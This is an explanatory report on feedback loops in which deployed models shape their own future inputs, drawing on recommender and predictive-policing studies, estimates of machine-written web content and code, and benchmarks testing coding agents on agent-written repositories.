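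The world may also respond in jumps. Farina and Perdomo cite evidence from Wisconsin's public schools, where students' chances of graduating change abruptly at the predicted score below which schools step in to help. Code review and search ranking also have cut-offs. Slightly better wording might move a page into the results that an agent reads, so the effect of small changes might not predict the effect of a larger one.

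**Several deployers** can make a loop unstable even when no single one would. Suppose two companies' models predict the same outcome, which averages 10 + 0.6θ₁ + 0.6θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the models' predictions. Either company could hold the other's model fixed, measure a sensitivity of 0.6 and conclude that it was safely below the threshold of 1. But if both start at 0 and keep retraining, their predictions go to 10, 22 and 36.4 and keep rising, because the combined sensitivity is 1.2. Farina and Perdomo extend their result on mixtures to many deployers, but the extended result would still not tell one company how strongly the others' models affect its surroundings.

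The largest gap is that nobody knows the distribution map *D*(θ) for a real system. Kehrenberg and colleagues are aware of no work that has collected one from real deployments. Collecting one would require releasing many models and recording what followed each, which would be expensive and sometimes unethical. Experiments instead use invented distributions, or real datasets with an invented response added. Brown and colleagues also say that an institution has no clear way to verify that a fixed transition map exists, let alone how sensitive it is, and they advise reading their guarantees as conditional statements.

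The reasoning behind the threshold still applies. A loop settles if a disturbance gets smaller each time it goes round, and a developer can estimate whether it does without a convex loss or a complete map. In the worked example, three successive predictions are enough to calculate the factor by which a disturbance changes each round, (33.1 − 21)/(21 − 10) = 1.1. Hardt shows that this shortcut fails if the world is also changing for other reasons, which it usually is. Gao and colleagues estimate sensitivity by deliberately varying what they deploy, and find that confidence intervals can be much too narrow if the calculation leaves out errors inherited from earlier rounds.

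For a frozen coding agent, the relevant sensitivity is how much worse its work gets as the surrounding code gets worse. Suppose 2% of its new code is flawed when it works in a clean repository, and every extra percentage point of flawed code around it adds *k* points to that rate. Suppose also that the agent replaces a tenth of the repository each month and nobody corrects its mistakes. The flawed share eventually reaches 2%/(1 − *k*), which is 4% if *k* is 0.5 and 20% if *k* is 0.9. Monitoring would be slow to reveal the difference, because a repository that started clean would be only 1.8% or 2.3% flawed after a year. Tests before release could reveal it sooner. Both agents would produce 2% flawed code in a clean repository, but 7% and 11% in one where a tenth of the code was already flawed.

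## What recommender systems showed about testing under feedback

Recommender systems, which choose the videos, products or posts that people see online, are a long-running case of models that shape their own later inputs. People mostly click on what the system shows them, and their clicks become training data for the next version. A video that is never shown gets few clicks, so the next version is unlikely to show it either. The click data look the same whether people dislike the video or have never seen it.

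*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) uses the term algorithmic confounding for the way a recommender's data mix people's preferences with the system's own influence. Lending has a similar problem. Fybish and Susnjak point out that a bank using a model to approve loans may later have repayment data only for the loans it approved. Researchers have studied such feedback loops long enough to ask whether tests before release predicted what happened afterwards.

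### A model that collects its own evidence

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a very simple version of the loop, in which one officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn of red balls (for A) and black balls (for B) represents the crime records so far. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

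Suppose the urn starts with one ball of each colour, and the officer finds a crime on every visit to either district. If the first draw is red, the urn holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of visiting A next is 67%. A second red draw raises the chance to 75%, and a third raises it to 80%. Someone estimating crime from the urn would now conclude that A has four times as much as B, although the districts are identical. Three red draws in a row have a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or 1/4, and three black draws are just as likely, so the chance of a four-to-one imbalance after three days is 1/2. The share of red balls eventually settles, but with this starting urn it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%.

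A small real difference between the districts leads to a worse result. If the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, B should get about 52% of the visits. B gets 52.4% of new balls when the urn is evenly split, and 90.8% when it holds 90% of the balls. Its share of new balls is always slightly above its share of the urn, so the officer ends up going only to B. This is a stable point in the sense of performative prediction, because an officer who never visits A collects no evidence against the policy.

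Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with estimates of drug use in the two districts of Oakland, California, that had the most recorded incidents. The busier district should have received 56.7% of the police, but the simulation sent it 100%. Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop because, in the model, they don't depend on where the officer goes. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the paper's formula gives the busier district about 60% of visits, which is still slightly too high.

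### Simulated audiences

Chaney and colleagues simulated communities of 100 users, with ten new items arriving in each round. The users had a good idea of what they liked, but they favoured items near the top of the recommended list. The researchers tested six recommenders. Four used common methods, such as ranking by popularity or inferring tastes from past choices. For comparison, one recommended items at random and one used everyone's true preferences. In one set-up, they trained each recommender once, after 50 rounds, and followed it for another 50. In the other, they started training after ten rounds and retrained in every round for the remaining 90.

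To measure how alike people's behaviour became, the researchers paired each user with the most similar other user. They divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one of them had chosen. Two users who each chose ten items, five of them the same, would score 5/15, or 33%. People with similar tastes should choose some of the same items, so the researchers used the overlap under ideal recommendations as the baseline.

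When the systems were trained only once, the overlap in users' choices rose slightly above the baseline and then returned to it. With repeated retraining, it rose above the baseline for every system except the random one and kept increasing, without a matching gain in how useful the choices were to users. The users who benefited least from their choices generally had the most overlap. A tester who followed only one release would have seen the small, temporary rise but missed the lasting one, which built up over many rounds of retraining.

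Those simulated users had fixed tastes. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulated a user whose tastes changed in response to recommendations. The user had a level of interest in each of 100 items, and the system showed five items at each of 5,000 steps. The user clicked half the time at an interest level of 0 and 73% of the time at a level of 1. For some items, each click raised the user's interest a little, and each showing without a click lowered it by the same amount. Once interest in such an item was above zero, it tended to grow, which made further clicks more likely.

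All the systems except random choice quickly narrowed both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests to about five items. Jiang and colleagues had built this tendency into the simulated user, so the speed of narrowing is more informative. A system given the user's exact current interests narrowed them faster than two that had to learn them by trial and error. This is a problem for testing because developers usually look for accuracy before release, and here accuracy sped up the feedback loop. A small amount of random noise made the accurate system narrow interests even faster, because it sometimes led the system to items that reinforced themselves more strongly. Larger amounts slowed the narrowing.

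### Whether scores on old data predict results in use

Before trying a recommender on live users, developers usually test it offline by checking how well it predicts ratings or clicks in a log of past behaviour. Chaney and colleagues warn that this test favours recommenders similar to the one the platform was using when it collected the log. For example, the MovieLens datasets come from a website that recommends films by comparing users' tastes, so methods of that type will probably do well on them.

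In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020), Krauth, Dean and colleagues removed this bias by drawing the offline ratings at random. They tested eleven recommenders in six simulated environments. In the larger environments, each recommender started with 100,000 ratings, then made recommendations and retrained on the responses. In every environment, offline scores predicted well how highly users rated the recommended items. Above a certain level, though, further improvements in offline scores made little difference to online performance.

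Some systems performed very differently from what their offline scores suggested. In one environment, users grew fonder of topics they saw often, though too much repetition bored them. A system that recommended the same popular items to everyone scored about as well offline as random choice but got much higher ratings in use, because it pushed users' tastes towards a few topics. When tastes were kept fixed, it did no better than random choice. Changing tastes hindered a neural network called CF-NADE, which improved more slowly than a rival with a similar offline score. A third system, AutoRec, began barely above random but soon matched the best systems once it had trained on responses to its own recommendations. A fixed log contains none of these later responses, so an offline test could not have accounted for them.

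Offline testing probably works less well than these results suggest, because the starting data were unbiased. Krauth and colleagues treat failure in simulation as strong evidence against a system, but don't treat success as proof that it will work in the real world. The same rule seems sensible for simulated tests of language models.

Evidence from live systems is more mixed. *Off-line vs. On-line Evaluation of Recommender Systems in Small E-commerce* (2018) describes earlier work that found moderate correlations between a literature recommender's offline scores and its click rates, but also several cases where the offline scores failed to predict click rates.

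Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, ran a larger live test at the German retailer OTTO, where Wilm works. They trained one model with an adjustable balance between clicks and purchases, and randomly divided shoppers into five groups, each with a different balance. The test ran for two weeks in 2024 and covered about 26.5 million impressions.

The offline score for clicks measured how often the model ranked the item a shopper clicked in its top 20. When this score rose by 1%, the live click rate rose by 0.9%, but the share of clicks that led to a purchase fell by 0.2%. A separate score for purchases predicted that share, and multiplying the two scores gave a good predictor of units sold. So offline tests can work well on a real platform if the developer chooses the right score for the outcome. But the experiment lasted only two weeks, which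 is probably too short for shoppers' habits or the range of products to change much, so it is better evidence about immediate responses than about a loop that runs for years.

### What happened on Facebook and YouTube

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its news feed would favour posts likely to start conversations, under the name "meaningful social interactions". In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing internal company documents, that Facebook's researchers had found publishers and political parties shifting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism, which brought in comments and so reached more people. As with Grok's posts of July 2025, no earlier test could have included these posts. But it is hard to tell how much of the shift the ranking caused, because nobody could observe the same publishers over the same period without the new ranking.

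Even a recommender's direct effect is hard to measure. The obvious method is to count clicks on its recommendations. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) reports that, by this measure, recommenders account for roughly 10–30% of a site's activity and revenue, and argues that the estimate is probably too high. Someone looking at winter gloves might click on a recommended hat, but might have searched for a hat anyway.

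*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) compared what real people watched with what automated accounts, or bots, watched when they followed YouTube's recommendations. The viewing histories came from a large US panel. For each of 125 histories, four bots watched the same 60 videos from it, so YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed recommendations, with one taking the top suggestion beside the current video, one picking at random from the sidebar, and one picking at random from the homepage.

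On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The difference was small for people who watched centrist news and largest for heavy viewers of far-right channels. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history began copying someone with moderate tastes. Far-right videos essentially disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a small share remained on the homepage for all 90 videos after the switch. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watched mostly reflected their own preferences, and that any effect the recommender had was moderating.

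The study's conclusion covers only the period after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019. The researchers compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and acknowledge that a slower experiment might have given different results. A bot has no tastes to change, so this design can't detect slow persuasion. The real viewing histories came from people who already used YouTube with its recommendations, so some of what the study counts as preference may be the result of those recommendations.

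The two cases are compatible, because Facebook's documents described how publishers responded to a ranking, while the bots measured which existing videos YouTube offered to viewers. Recommendations could make an individual's viewing more moderate and still encourage creators to make more extreme videos. Someone testing only the first effect would get a reassuring result and miss the second.

### Remedies and their requirements

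If a platform records the probability of each choice its system makes, it can correct for the system's influence on the data. Ensign and colleagues use this idea to repair the policing model. Suppose an officer visits district A on 90 days and district B on ten, and finds a crime on a tenth of the visits in each. The records show nine crimes in A and one in B. Dividing each count by the district's share of visits gives 9/0.9 = 10 and 1/0.1 = 10, which correctly reflects the equal crime rates. Ensign and colleagues achieve the same balance by randomly discarding 90% of the discoveries in A and 10% of those in B. With this change, the Oakland simulation appeared to settle at the correct rates. The repair assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it might not work otherwise.

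The same arithmetic can estimate how a new recommender would perform before its release. Suppose the old system showed headline X to 900 randomly chosen visitors and headline Y to another 100, and X received 90 clicks and Y 20. If the new system would show each headline half the time, each click on X counts as 0.5/0.9 and each click on Y as 0.5/0.1. The estimate is 50 + 100 = 150 clicks per 1,000 visitors.

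This works only if the old system had some chance of making every choice the new one might make. Very small chances also make the estimate unreliable. If the old system had shown Y with a probability of one in a thousand, a single click on Y would count as 500, and the estimate would depend almost entirely on luck. The method also estimates only how visitors respond to what they see at the time, so it can't predict how publishers will rewrite their headlines once the new system is in use.

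Random exploration creates the necessary variety by sometimes showing items that the system would not have chosen. Krauth and colleagues tried it with two recommenders that started with only 1,000 ratings each. Exploration made both better at predicting ratings across all users and items. Ratings of the items they recommended rose for one recommender under some settings, but fell for the other as randomness increased. Each setting was tried only once, so this difference needs more evidence.

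Exploration may also need a steady supply of new material. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, even random recommendations slowly pushed users' interests to extremes when the set of items was fixed. Adding new items over time stopped this for random choice and for the learning systems that explored enough, but not for the systems that always picked the items already known to do best. An operator therefore needs control over what people see, a growing stock of items, and users who will tolerate some poor recommendations.

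A platform can also compare most of its users with a randomly chosen held-out group who receive no recommendations or stay on an older version. It has to maintain this group for as long as the feedback loop takes to develop, and the recommendations other users receive must not affect the group. On Facebook, users held out from the new ranking would still have seen posts that publishers had written to do well under it.

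### What a language model on the open web lacks

Developers of language models can meet some of these requirements within their own products. They can randomly assign users to different versions, record how likely the model was to produce each answer, and vary which documents a search tool returns. They have much less control once an output leaves the product.

When one coding agent's function becomes another agent's input, nobody has recorded how likely each step was, from the code review to the later search. The developer may know how likely its model was to write the function, but not how likely the function was to come back as input, so it can't divide by that probability, which was possible in the policing example. A police force knows where it sent its officers, but a developer often can't tell which code on the web came from its model.

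Exploration is also riskier when a model's outputs leave the product. A platform can stop showing a poor recommendation at any time. If a developer let a model publish unusual code or pages as an experiment, other people could copy them, and the developer could not withdraw the copies.

The most serious problem is the lack of an unexposed comparison group, because people who never use the model still search the same web and build on the same public code as everyone else. Suppose 2% of an assistant's answers were wrong when a new version came out, and a year later the figure is 5% for people using that version and 4% for a held-out group still using the old one. The one-point difference between the groups can be attributed to the choice of version. The two-point rise in the held-out group could have come from the new version's outputs spreading across the web, from competitors' outputs or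 from something unrelated to AI, and there is no way to tell which from this comparison. Web pages saved before chatbots became common are free of this influence, but they are out of date in many other ways, so they can't stand in for today's web without AI.

Developers can still make comparisons when the surroundings are small enough to copy. A developer can make two copies of a repository, let agents work in one and people in the other, and then give a model the same new task in both. Hosseinmardi and colleagues similarly gave their bots identical histories before separating them. This test can measure how the model responds to machine-written surroundings. To predict the effect after release, the developer also needs to know how much machine-written material the model will encounter.

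## Measuring how much of the web and of software is machine-written

In August 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation, estimated that 10% of English-language web pages show significant signs of AI authorship (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*). Pew also reported a figure of over a third, which covered only pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 (The Next Web, 2026). Slashdot's headline, *One-Third of Web Pages are Now Written With AI, Says Pew Research*, left out that restriction.

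Three quantities are easy to confuse. The stock is the machine-written share of all pages that exist on a given date. The flow is the machine-written share of pages published in a given period, such as a quarter. The exposure is the machine-written share of pages that a model retrieves. Exposure matters most to a tester because the retrieved pages enter the model's context window, while the stock and the flow help predict how exposure will change.

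### About a quarter of pages with enough text to test

The largest study of existing web pages is *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, October 2026), which covers 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that takes regular snapshots of the web. The researchers estimate that 23.6% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. These figures include text that a person wrote and a model revised, so they cover more than machine-written text.

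The estimated machine-written share varies widely around the average. It is 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. It is 29.5% on .com sites but about 6% on .edu and .gov sites. Visokay and colleagues also ranked sites by how many links they receive from other well-linked sites. The share was 11.6% in the best-connected group, which includes Wix and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% in the least connected, which includes small businesses and personal sites.

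Pew's 10% covers English pages, so the closest comparison is with 32.8%, which is more than three times as high. The two studies aren't independent. According to the methodology page of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Pew also sampled Common Crawl and used the same detector, Open Pangram, a free model from the company Pangram. Much of the gap comes from which pages each study counted. Unlike Pew, Visokay and colleagues left out pages with less than 500 characters of main text, which removed about 42% of the archive, and corrected for the detector's errors.

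Visokay and colleagues calculate that Open Pangram would flag 13–19% of English pages without their text filter. That whole range lies above Pew's 10%, although they describe it as bracketing that figure, so part of the gap remains unexplained. The studies may have used different cut-off scores for flagging a page. Neither study covers pages behind logins, text inside apps or most short posts on social media.

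### Why half of new articles can be machine-written while the stock is lower

The best-known figures for the share of new online articles written by AI come from Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*. Graphite ran three detectors on 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl and averaged the results. Mainly AI-generated articles made up 35.9% of new articles a year after ChatGPT's release, 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026. Graphite hypothesizes that the share stopped growing because such articles do badly in search. This explanation deserves more caution than the counts, because Graphite's business is helping companies appear in search results and chatbot answers.

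Other estimates for recent pages are lower. A study by Dolezal and colleagues, cited by Pew Research Center, found AI-generated or AI-assisted text on 35% of newly published websites. Pew's own figure for pages published since ChatGPT's release was also 35%, but it covers almost four years of publishing, and only 10–15% of the pages Pew sampled had a date.

A level flow and a rising stock are compatible, because old pages take time to disappear or become outnumbered. If new pages replace a fraction *r* of the archive each year, and the pages they replace are typical of it, then

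yearly change in the stock = *r* × (flow − stock).

Suppose that *r* is 25% and the flow stays at 50%. The estimates by Visokay and colleagues imply a stock of about 11% in January 2025. The stock would still rise to 21%, 28% and 34% after one, two and three years.

In this calculation the yearly gain shrinks from about 10 points to 7 and then 5, but Visokay and colleagues found that growth had sped up. A level flow with steady replacement can't explain that acceleration. One possible reason for it is that Graphite counts only articles, while the stock also includes shop pages and small firms' websites, whose owners may have started using AI later. Owners can also rewrite an old page with a model, which changes the stock without adding a new article.

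The faster growth doesn't seem to come from Visokay and colleagues' statistical model, since Pew's uncorrected share for .com pages also grew faster. It rose by about 1.9 points a year between the first halves of 2023 and 2025, then by 3.9 points in the following year. But Pew used the same detector, so a change in the detector's performance could have affected both results.

### What chatbots actually cite

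Search engines and chatbots don't choose pages at random, so the machine-written share of the pages they select can be higher or lower than the share on the web as a whole. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, measured this share for ChatGPT as a starting point for their simulations of retrieval. They asked ChatGPT roughly a thousand questions and ran the detector GPTZero on the pages it cited. GPTZero classed 38.9% of the pages as wholly or partly AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in June.

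Those averages mostly reflect comparison questions. The set had 843 questions comparing products, brands, places and the like, and only 159 on more general subjects, such as how to improve a personal brand. In June the machine-written share was 45.8% for the comparisons and 27.5% for the general questions. If both kinds counted equally, the average would be about 31% in January and 37% in June. Exposure rose for both kinds, so the growth doesn't depend on the weighting.

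Druck and Smith work for Graphite, and marketers have a particular interest in comparison questions because an answer can recommend a client. Druck and Smith's result also fits poorly with Graphite's earlier article, which reports that AI-generated articles "largely do not appear in Google and ChatGPT".

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four chatbots. Of the pages the chatbots cited whose text could be collected, Pangram's commercial detector flagged about 16% as machine-written. The share was 7.3% for ChatGPT, 9.4% for Perplexity, 14.7% for Gemini and 27.8% for Copilot.

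ChatGPT's exposure was therefore more than five times as high in the Graphite study. The difference in subjects probably explains much of this gap, because official sources cover health and politics more fully than topics such as the best running shoes. In the Allaham and Diakopoulos study, government websites received a third of the citations to the 25 most-cited sites. Those 25 sites supplied only 2.9% of the AI-generated pages, and nearly all the rest came from sites that the chatbots rarely cited.

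The studies also used different detectors. Druck and Smith counted every page that GPTZero labelled as mixed, while Allaham and Diakopoulos left out an ambiguous category. A developer can't simply adopt either figure. A figure of 40% may be realistic if the developer's users mostly compare products, but the figure for a health assistant could be nearer 10%. Both studies also miss pages that a chatbot read but didn't cite. The developer's own search logs are a better source because they would include those pages.

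### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

A detector makes two kinds of mistake. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written pages that it flags, and the detection rate is the share of machine-written pages that it flags. The flagged share mixes the two:

flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate.

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate).

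The Rogan–Gladen correction estimates the true share of machine-written pages from the share a detector flags and the detector's error rates. Suppose a detector flags 20% of all pages, and it is known to catch 80% of machine-written pages and wrongly flag 2% of human-written ones. The true share is (0.20 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02), or about 23%. False positives matter most when the true share is small. If only 1% of the pages were machine-written, the same detector would flag 2.8% of them, and most of those flags would be wrong.

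The correction is accurate only if the two rates are, and rates from standard test sets can be misleading. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram to flag 1% of the human texts in a test set. They then ran it on pages from before 2022, which they assume contain almost no machine-written text. It flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language, apparently because of standard site templates.

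A test set can also overstate a detector's accuracy if the detector trained on similar text. Open Pangram appeared to catch 89.9% of fully AI-generated English text with such sets included, but caught 72.5% without them. For other languages, the rate was only 36.3%.

Allaham and Diakopoulos found a similar gap between detectors' accuracy on test sets and on real pages. Pangram and GPTZero classified all 400 texts in their test set correctly, but each missed about 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-written. Nobody could confirm that every article was machine-written, so the true miss rate may be lower. If Pangram did miss 31% of machine-written pages and had no false positives, the 16% of cited pages it flagged would correspond to a true share of about 23%.

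### When newer models are harder to detect

A falling detection rate can hide growth in machine-written text. Continuing the invented example, suppose the true share rises from 23% to 30%, but newer models' text is harder to recognise and the detection rate drops from 80% to 60%. The flagged share is now 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.02, or 19.4%. A tester who still used the old detection rate would estimate the true share at 22% and conclude that machine-written text had become slightly rarer.

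Graphite's level flow could contain this kind of error. With a false-positive rate of 1.8%, detectors would flag 49.9% of articles if the true share were 50% and they caught 98% of AI articles, or if the true share were 60% and they caught 82%. Graphite did test its detectors on articles by GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and no detector missed more than 5% of any model's articles. But it generated all these articles with one simple method and left them unedited. It didn't test AI drafts that a person had rewritten, which may be harder to recognise.

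The signs of machine writing seem to change over time, judging by Pew's word counts. On pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes became about 30% more frequent between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Over the same period, a group of words typical of AI, including "delve" and "tapestry", became slightly less frequent, as did sentences of the form "it's not just X, it's Y". Newer models may produce some of these patterns less often, or writers may have learned to remove them.

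Visokay and colleagues allow the detectors' error rates to shift once, after 2021, and then hold them fixed. Their 95% range of 22.9–24.4% depends on that assumption. With no shift, the estimate for August 2026 was 27.7%, though that version fitted the data much worse. In a small pilot they let the false-positive rate keep changing, and the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how freely it could change. A rise in flags can result from more machine-written text or more false positives, and it isn't possible to tell which from the flags alone.

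The study's second detector, Binoculars, did little to settle this. It measures how predictable a text is to a language model, and it did barely better than chance on web pages. It flagged only 8–13% of the recent pages that Open Pangram flagged. Several detectors show the rise, so it is hard to doubt, but the estimate of "about a quarter" is much less certain than its narrow range suggests.

Testers who measure how much machine-written material their own product encounters can reduce this uncertainty by regularly re-estimating the detector's detection rate and false-positive rate. To estimate the detection rate, they can test the detector on pages that current models write to resemble those the product retrieves, including some that people have then edited. To estimate the false-positive rate, they can test it on pages of the same kind from before 2022.

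### Counting code that agents wrote

In software, the stock is the share of a repository's code that agents wrote, the flow is their share of newly added code, and the exposure is their share of the code an agent reads during a task.

The most striking published figures are AI companies' own reports of how much of their new code is machine-written. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Google has reported 75% for its own code. Outsiders can't check these figures, and companies can count differently. A function that an agent drafted and an engineer rewrote might count as machine-written at one company but not at another. Both companies also sell coding agents and may use them far more than an ordinary software firm does.

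Even an accurate flow of 80% isn't enough to estimate the stock. As an invented example, suppose a repository starts with a million human-written lines and gains 300,000 in a year, of which agents write 80%. The stock is then 240,000 agent-written lines out of 1.3 million, or about 18%. Exposure could be much higher, because work tends to cluster around recent code. If half the lines an agent reads come from the past year, its exposure is 40%.

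In public repositories, researchers can count commits (saved changes) and pull requests (proposals to merge changes) that carry an AI agent's name. Some agents add a line naming themselves as co-author of each commit, and some open pull requests from their own accounts. These counts generally understate AI use because they miss code that a programmer pasted from a chatbot, accepted as an automatic completion, or committed with the co-author line switched off.

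A label works like a detector with almost no false positives, so the correction becomes

true share = labelled share / labelling rate,

where the labelling rate is the share of agent-written commits that carry a label. Suppose that 6% of commits have one. If agents label half their commits, the true share is 12%, but if they label a fifth, it is 30%. Growth rates have the same weakness. If a popular tool began adding labels by default and the labelling rate doubled, the labelled share would double too, even if nobody used agents any more than before.

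Counting all the pull requests that agents open can also overstate how much of their code enters a repository, because reviewers reject some of them. Merged changes are a better measure, though counting them treats a one-line fix and a 5,000-line feature alike. Detectors built for prose won't solve the labelling problem without separate tests on code, because strict formatting rules in code probably remove many of the style differences these detectors rely on.

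Developers can measure exposure more directly in projects they control by logging every file an agent opens and looking up which commit last changed each line. Lines last changed before coding models existed are human-written, lines labelled as an agent's are machine-written, and the rest are uncertain. If 35% of the lines an agent read were labelled and another 25% were uncertain, its exposure would be between 35% and 60%, and a tester could run the same tasks at both ends of that range.

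## Testing coding agents on code that agents wrote

A log of the files an agent opens shows how much machine-written code it reads, but neither the log nor the usual coding benchmarks show whether that code makes its work worse. Each task in SWE-bench, on which many of them are based, uses a problem reported in a public software project, with the project restored to its state just before the developers fixed it. The agent reads the report and changes the code. Hidden tests that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it then check whether the agent solved the problem, and hidden tests that passed both times check whether it broke anything else. The tester discards the agent's change and restores another snapshot for the next task, so the agent never has to build on its own earlier changes.

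Every task therefore starts from the developers' code. Leaving awkward or subtly faulty code behind doesn't lower an agent's score, because no later task builds on that code. Arranging tasks in a sequence doesn't always fix this. *EvoArena* (2026) includes 50 chains of software tasks from 12 projects, but the code at each step comes from a reference history, so agents never inherit their own mistakes.

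Researchers have used two designs to fill the gap. A paired test runs the same task twice, once on human-written code and once on machine-written code, and keeps everything else the same. A chained test starts each task from whatever the agent left after the previous one.

### Paired tests

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, built a framework, CodeThread, that turns existing benchmark tasks into paired tests. The procedure has four steps:

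1. Delete the bodies of selected functions, leaving their names and inputs in place.
2. Have a language model describe what the missing functions should do, and have an agent write them again.
3. Keep the agent's version only if it passes all the tests that the original code passed and still fails the tests for the benchmark's own problem. As far as the tests can tell, the human and agent versions now do the same job, and both still need the fix.
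4. Give the agent the benchmark's problem twice, once on each version, and compare how often it succeeds.

The researchers drew 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks and tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. They made 16 comparisons, one for each model on each benchmark, using only tasks that got through step 3 for all four models. Success rates were lower on agent code in 12 comparisons, higher in three and equal in one. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM on SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks involve long edits across several files. The largest gain was 6.2 points, for Claude, but this was only one extra success because the benchmark had just 16 shared tasks.

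The published counts for every task each model attempted add up to 2,560 pairs. Across these pairs, the success rate fell from 53% on human code to 48% on agent code. The drop was nearly 9 percentage points for GLM and 1 point for GPT-5.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has agents create the code through ordinary maintenance work. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three changes each, taken from the histories of 50 Python projects. Each change became a task with a written request and hidden tests. The researchers replayed the developers' own changes to confirm that earlier tests kept passing, except for a few that a later change made obsolete.

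An agent does the second and third tasks twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of its own. Every task starts in a fresh session, so only the code carries over. The experiment covered five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and produced 1,996 pairs of runs.

On average, agents' success rate on the later tasks was 5.6 points lower when they built on their own code than when they built on the developers' code. All ten combinations of system and model did worse. The gap was 4.0 points at the second task and 7.2 at the third. At the first task, where both runs start from identical code and should differ only by chance, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction. When success also required every earlier test to pass, the rate was 33.6% on the developers' code and 19.6% on the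 agents' own, a gap of 14.0 points.

### Failures that the next task inherits

One sequence comes from python_unidiff, a library that reads records of the changes between two versions of a file. The first task was to add a helper function that accepts such a record as a string. The developers wrapped the string so the library could read it like an open file. Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, instead split the string into lines. This dropped the line-ending characters, and the hidden tests failed. The agent couldn't see those tests, so the fault stayed in the code.

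The second task was to make the library's main object accept strings directly. The same agent wrapped the string and passed when it started from the developers' code. When it started from its own code, it read and reused its earlier line-splitting code and failed for the same reason.

Pan and colleagues define an inherited test failure as a test from an earlier task that already fails in the code a later task starts from. When agents built on their own code, 68% of the later tasks began with at least one such failure. The agents finished 1.9% of those tasks with every test passing, compared with 23.7% when they did the same tasks on the developers' code.

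Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which penalizes agents for old failures they weren't asked to fix. But agents also solved the new task 7.6 points less often. Some inherited failures occurred because an agent chose a function name the tests didn't expect, which is arguably not a fault in the code. When the researchers looked only at code that ran but gave wrong results, the gap on the new task was still 4.4 points.

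These failures seem to accumulate more than they cause new ones. Even on the developers' code, agents failed over half of the later tasks, and an inherited failure raised the failure rate by 7.6 percentage points. Agents kept making new mistakes at roughly their usual rate and almost never repaired the old ones.

Agents should do better than this on a project with a good test suite, because they could run the tests from earlier tasks and see what they had broken. SWE-Maintain kept those tests hidden throughout. The 68% is therefore more realistic for projects with thin test suites, or for faults that the visible tests miss.

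### Whether code that passes its tests can still cause trouble

When the inherited code passed all the earlier tests, Pan and colleagues found no measurable disadvantage to agents working on their own code. They excluded a few tasks that they could not check or that the agents' earlier changes had already solved. On the remaining 619 pairs, agents succeeded 57.0% of the time on their own code and 54.3% on the developers' code. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.5 percentage points worse to 6.1 points better on the agents' own code.

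CodeThread compares only versions that pass the existing tests, and among these, agent code lowered success by about 5 points. If Pan and colleagues are right, a thorough test suite is most of the protection a project needs. Patel and colleagues disagree, and their view would mean that an agent can pass every test and still make the next agent's work harder.

**Chance** is probably not the main reason. Both groups ran each case only once, so a gap for one model on one benchmark could easily be luck. But in CodeThread the two versions led to different outcomes in 454 pairs, and the human version had the better outcome in 64.3% of them. If authorship made no difference, a split this uneven would be very unlikely, even allowing for the many tasks the four models shared. The interval from SWE-Maintain also rules out a 5-point drop. CodeThread lacks a check in which both runs start from identical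 code, which would directly show how much its results vary by chance.

The two studies have no model in common, and the gap in CodeThread varied widely between models. SWE-Maintain used newer models, which may write cleaner code or cope better with flawed code. Testing the same model on both benchmarks would help settle this.

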